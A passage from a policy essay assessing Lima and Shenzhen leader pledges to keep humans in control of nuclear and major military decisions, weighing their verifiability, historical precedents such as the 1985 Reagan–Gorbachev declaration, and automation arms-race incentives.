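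The codes reveal nothing about tactics, and a government could not invent an approval a month later. But it could leave some attacks out of the records, and no record can show whether the operator understood what was on the screen. Neither government has shown any interest in such a scheme for conventional weapons, let alone nuclear ones.

Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that Putin said the three-way declaration would not force countries to comply. The Lima and Shenzhen statements do not force them to comply either.

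### What such a promise is worth

A critic would say that the leaders gave up nothing, because they promised not to do something they had never intended to do. American policy already required human control over nuclear weapons before Lima. Xi has spent more than a decade tightening his personal control over the Chinese armed forces and is very unlikely to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise may also be harmful if voters think it has made them safer.

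The critic has some historical support. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first declared together in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. The leaders of five nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and as Croucher points out, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use.

After the original declaration, American and Soviet diplomats negotiated for two years, and in 1987 their governments agreed on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The declaration gave negotiators on both sides a principle their leaders had already accepted, though it did not cause everything that followed. Supporters of the Lima statement hope it will help in the same way. Sullivan called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to The Public's Radio (2024).

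No second step is publicly known, and in two years the governments have not announced any talks on what human control requires of a warning system or a missile crew. Beijing still refuses to discuss its arsenal. After Shenzhen, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that "we need much more than rhetoric". The dialogue on nuclear risks, which has no date yet, would be a natural place to start because Russia would take part.

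The other argument for such promises is that they make it harder for military planners to propose handing nuclear decisions to AI. Suppose a Chinese engineer proposes a system that launches missiles automatically if contact with Beijing is lost. Before Lima, he had to persuade his superiors that it would deter an attack; now he also has to ask them to explain to Xi why Xi should break his word. An American planner would face a similar obstacle and a legal one, since Congress wrote into law in December 2024 that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Lima probably did not cause that law, but it makes the law easier to defend against the complaint that China might not be restricting AI in the same way.

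If American officers came to believe that China had automated its missiles, they might want to automate their own so as not to be slower, and Chinese officers would reason the same way. Both countries would be worse off. The best reason to value the Lima sentence is that it may help prevent this, even though nobody can check that either side is keeping its promise. When each side prefers to keep humans in charge as long as the other does, neither has much to gain by breaking the promise. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait for a person to decide.

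The same reasoning is much weaker for the conventional operations that Bessent described. In a battle between drone swarms, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so each government would have a strong reason to cheat and a good chance of getting away with it.

It is also less clear that both governments intend to keep humans in control of military decisions. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Officials said they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. This suggests that the US government wants to keep its options open, and China has given no sign that it is different.

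A firm commitment on conventional force would therefore be worth more than the Lima statement, because it would rule out things that both armed forces may want to do. Bessent's version does not yet rule them out. The two governments could improve it without inspections by agreeing on what "major" means and which decisions need a person's approval. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Even one identical sentence about military decisions in both readouts would help, because officers in both countries would at least know what their leaders had promised.
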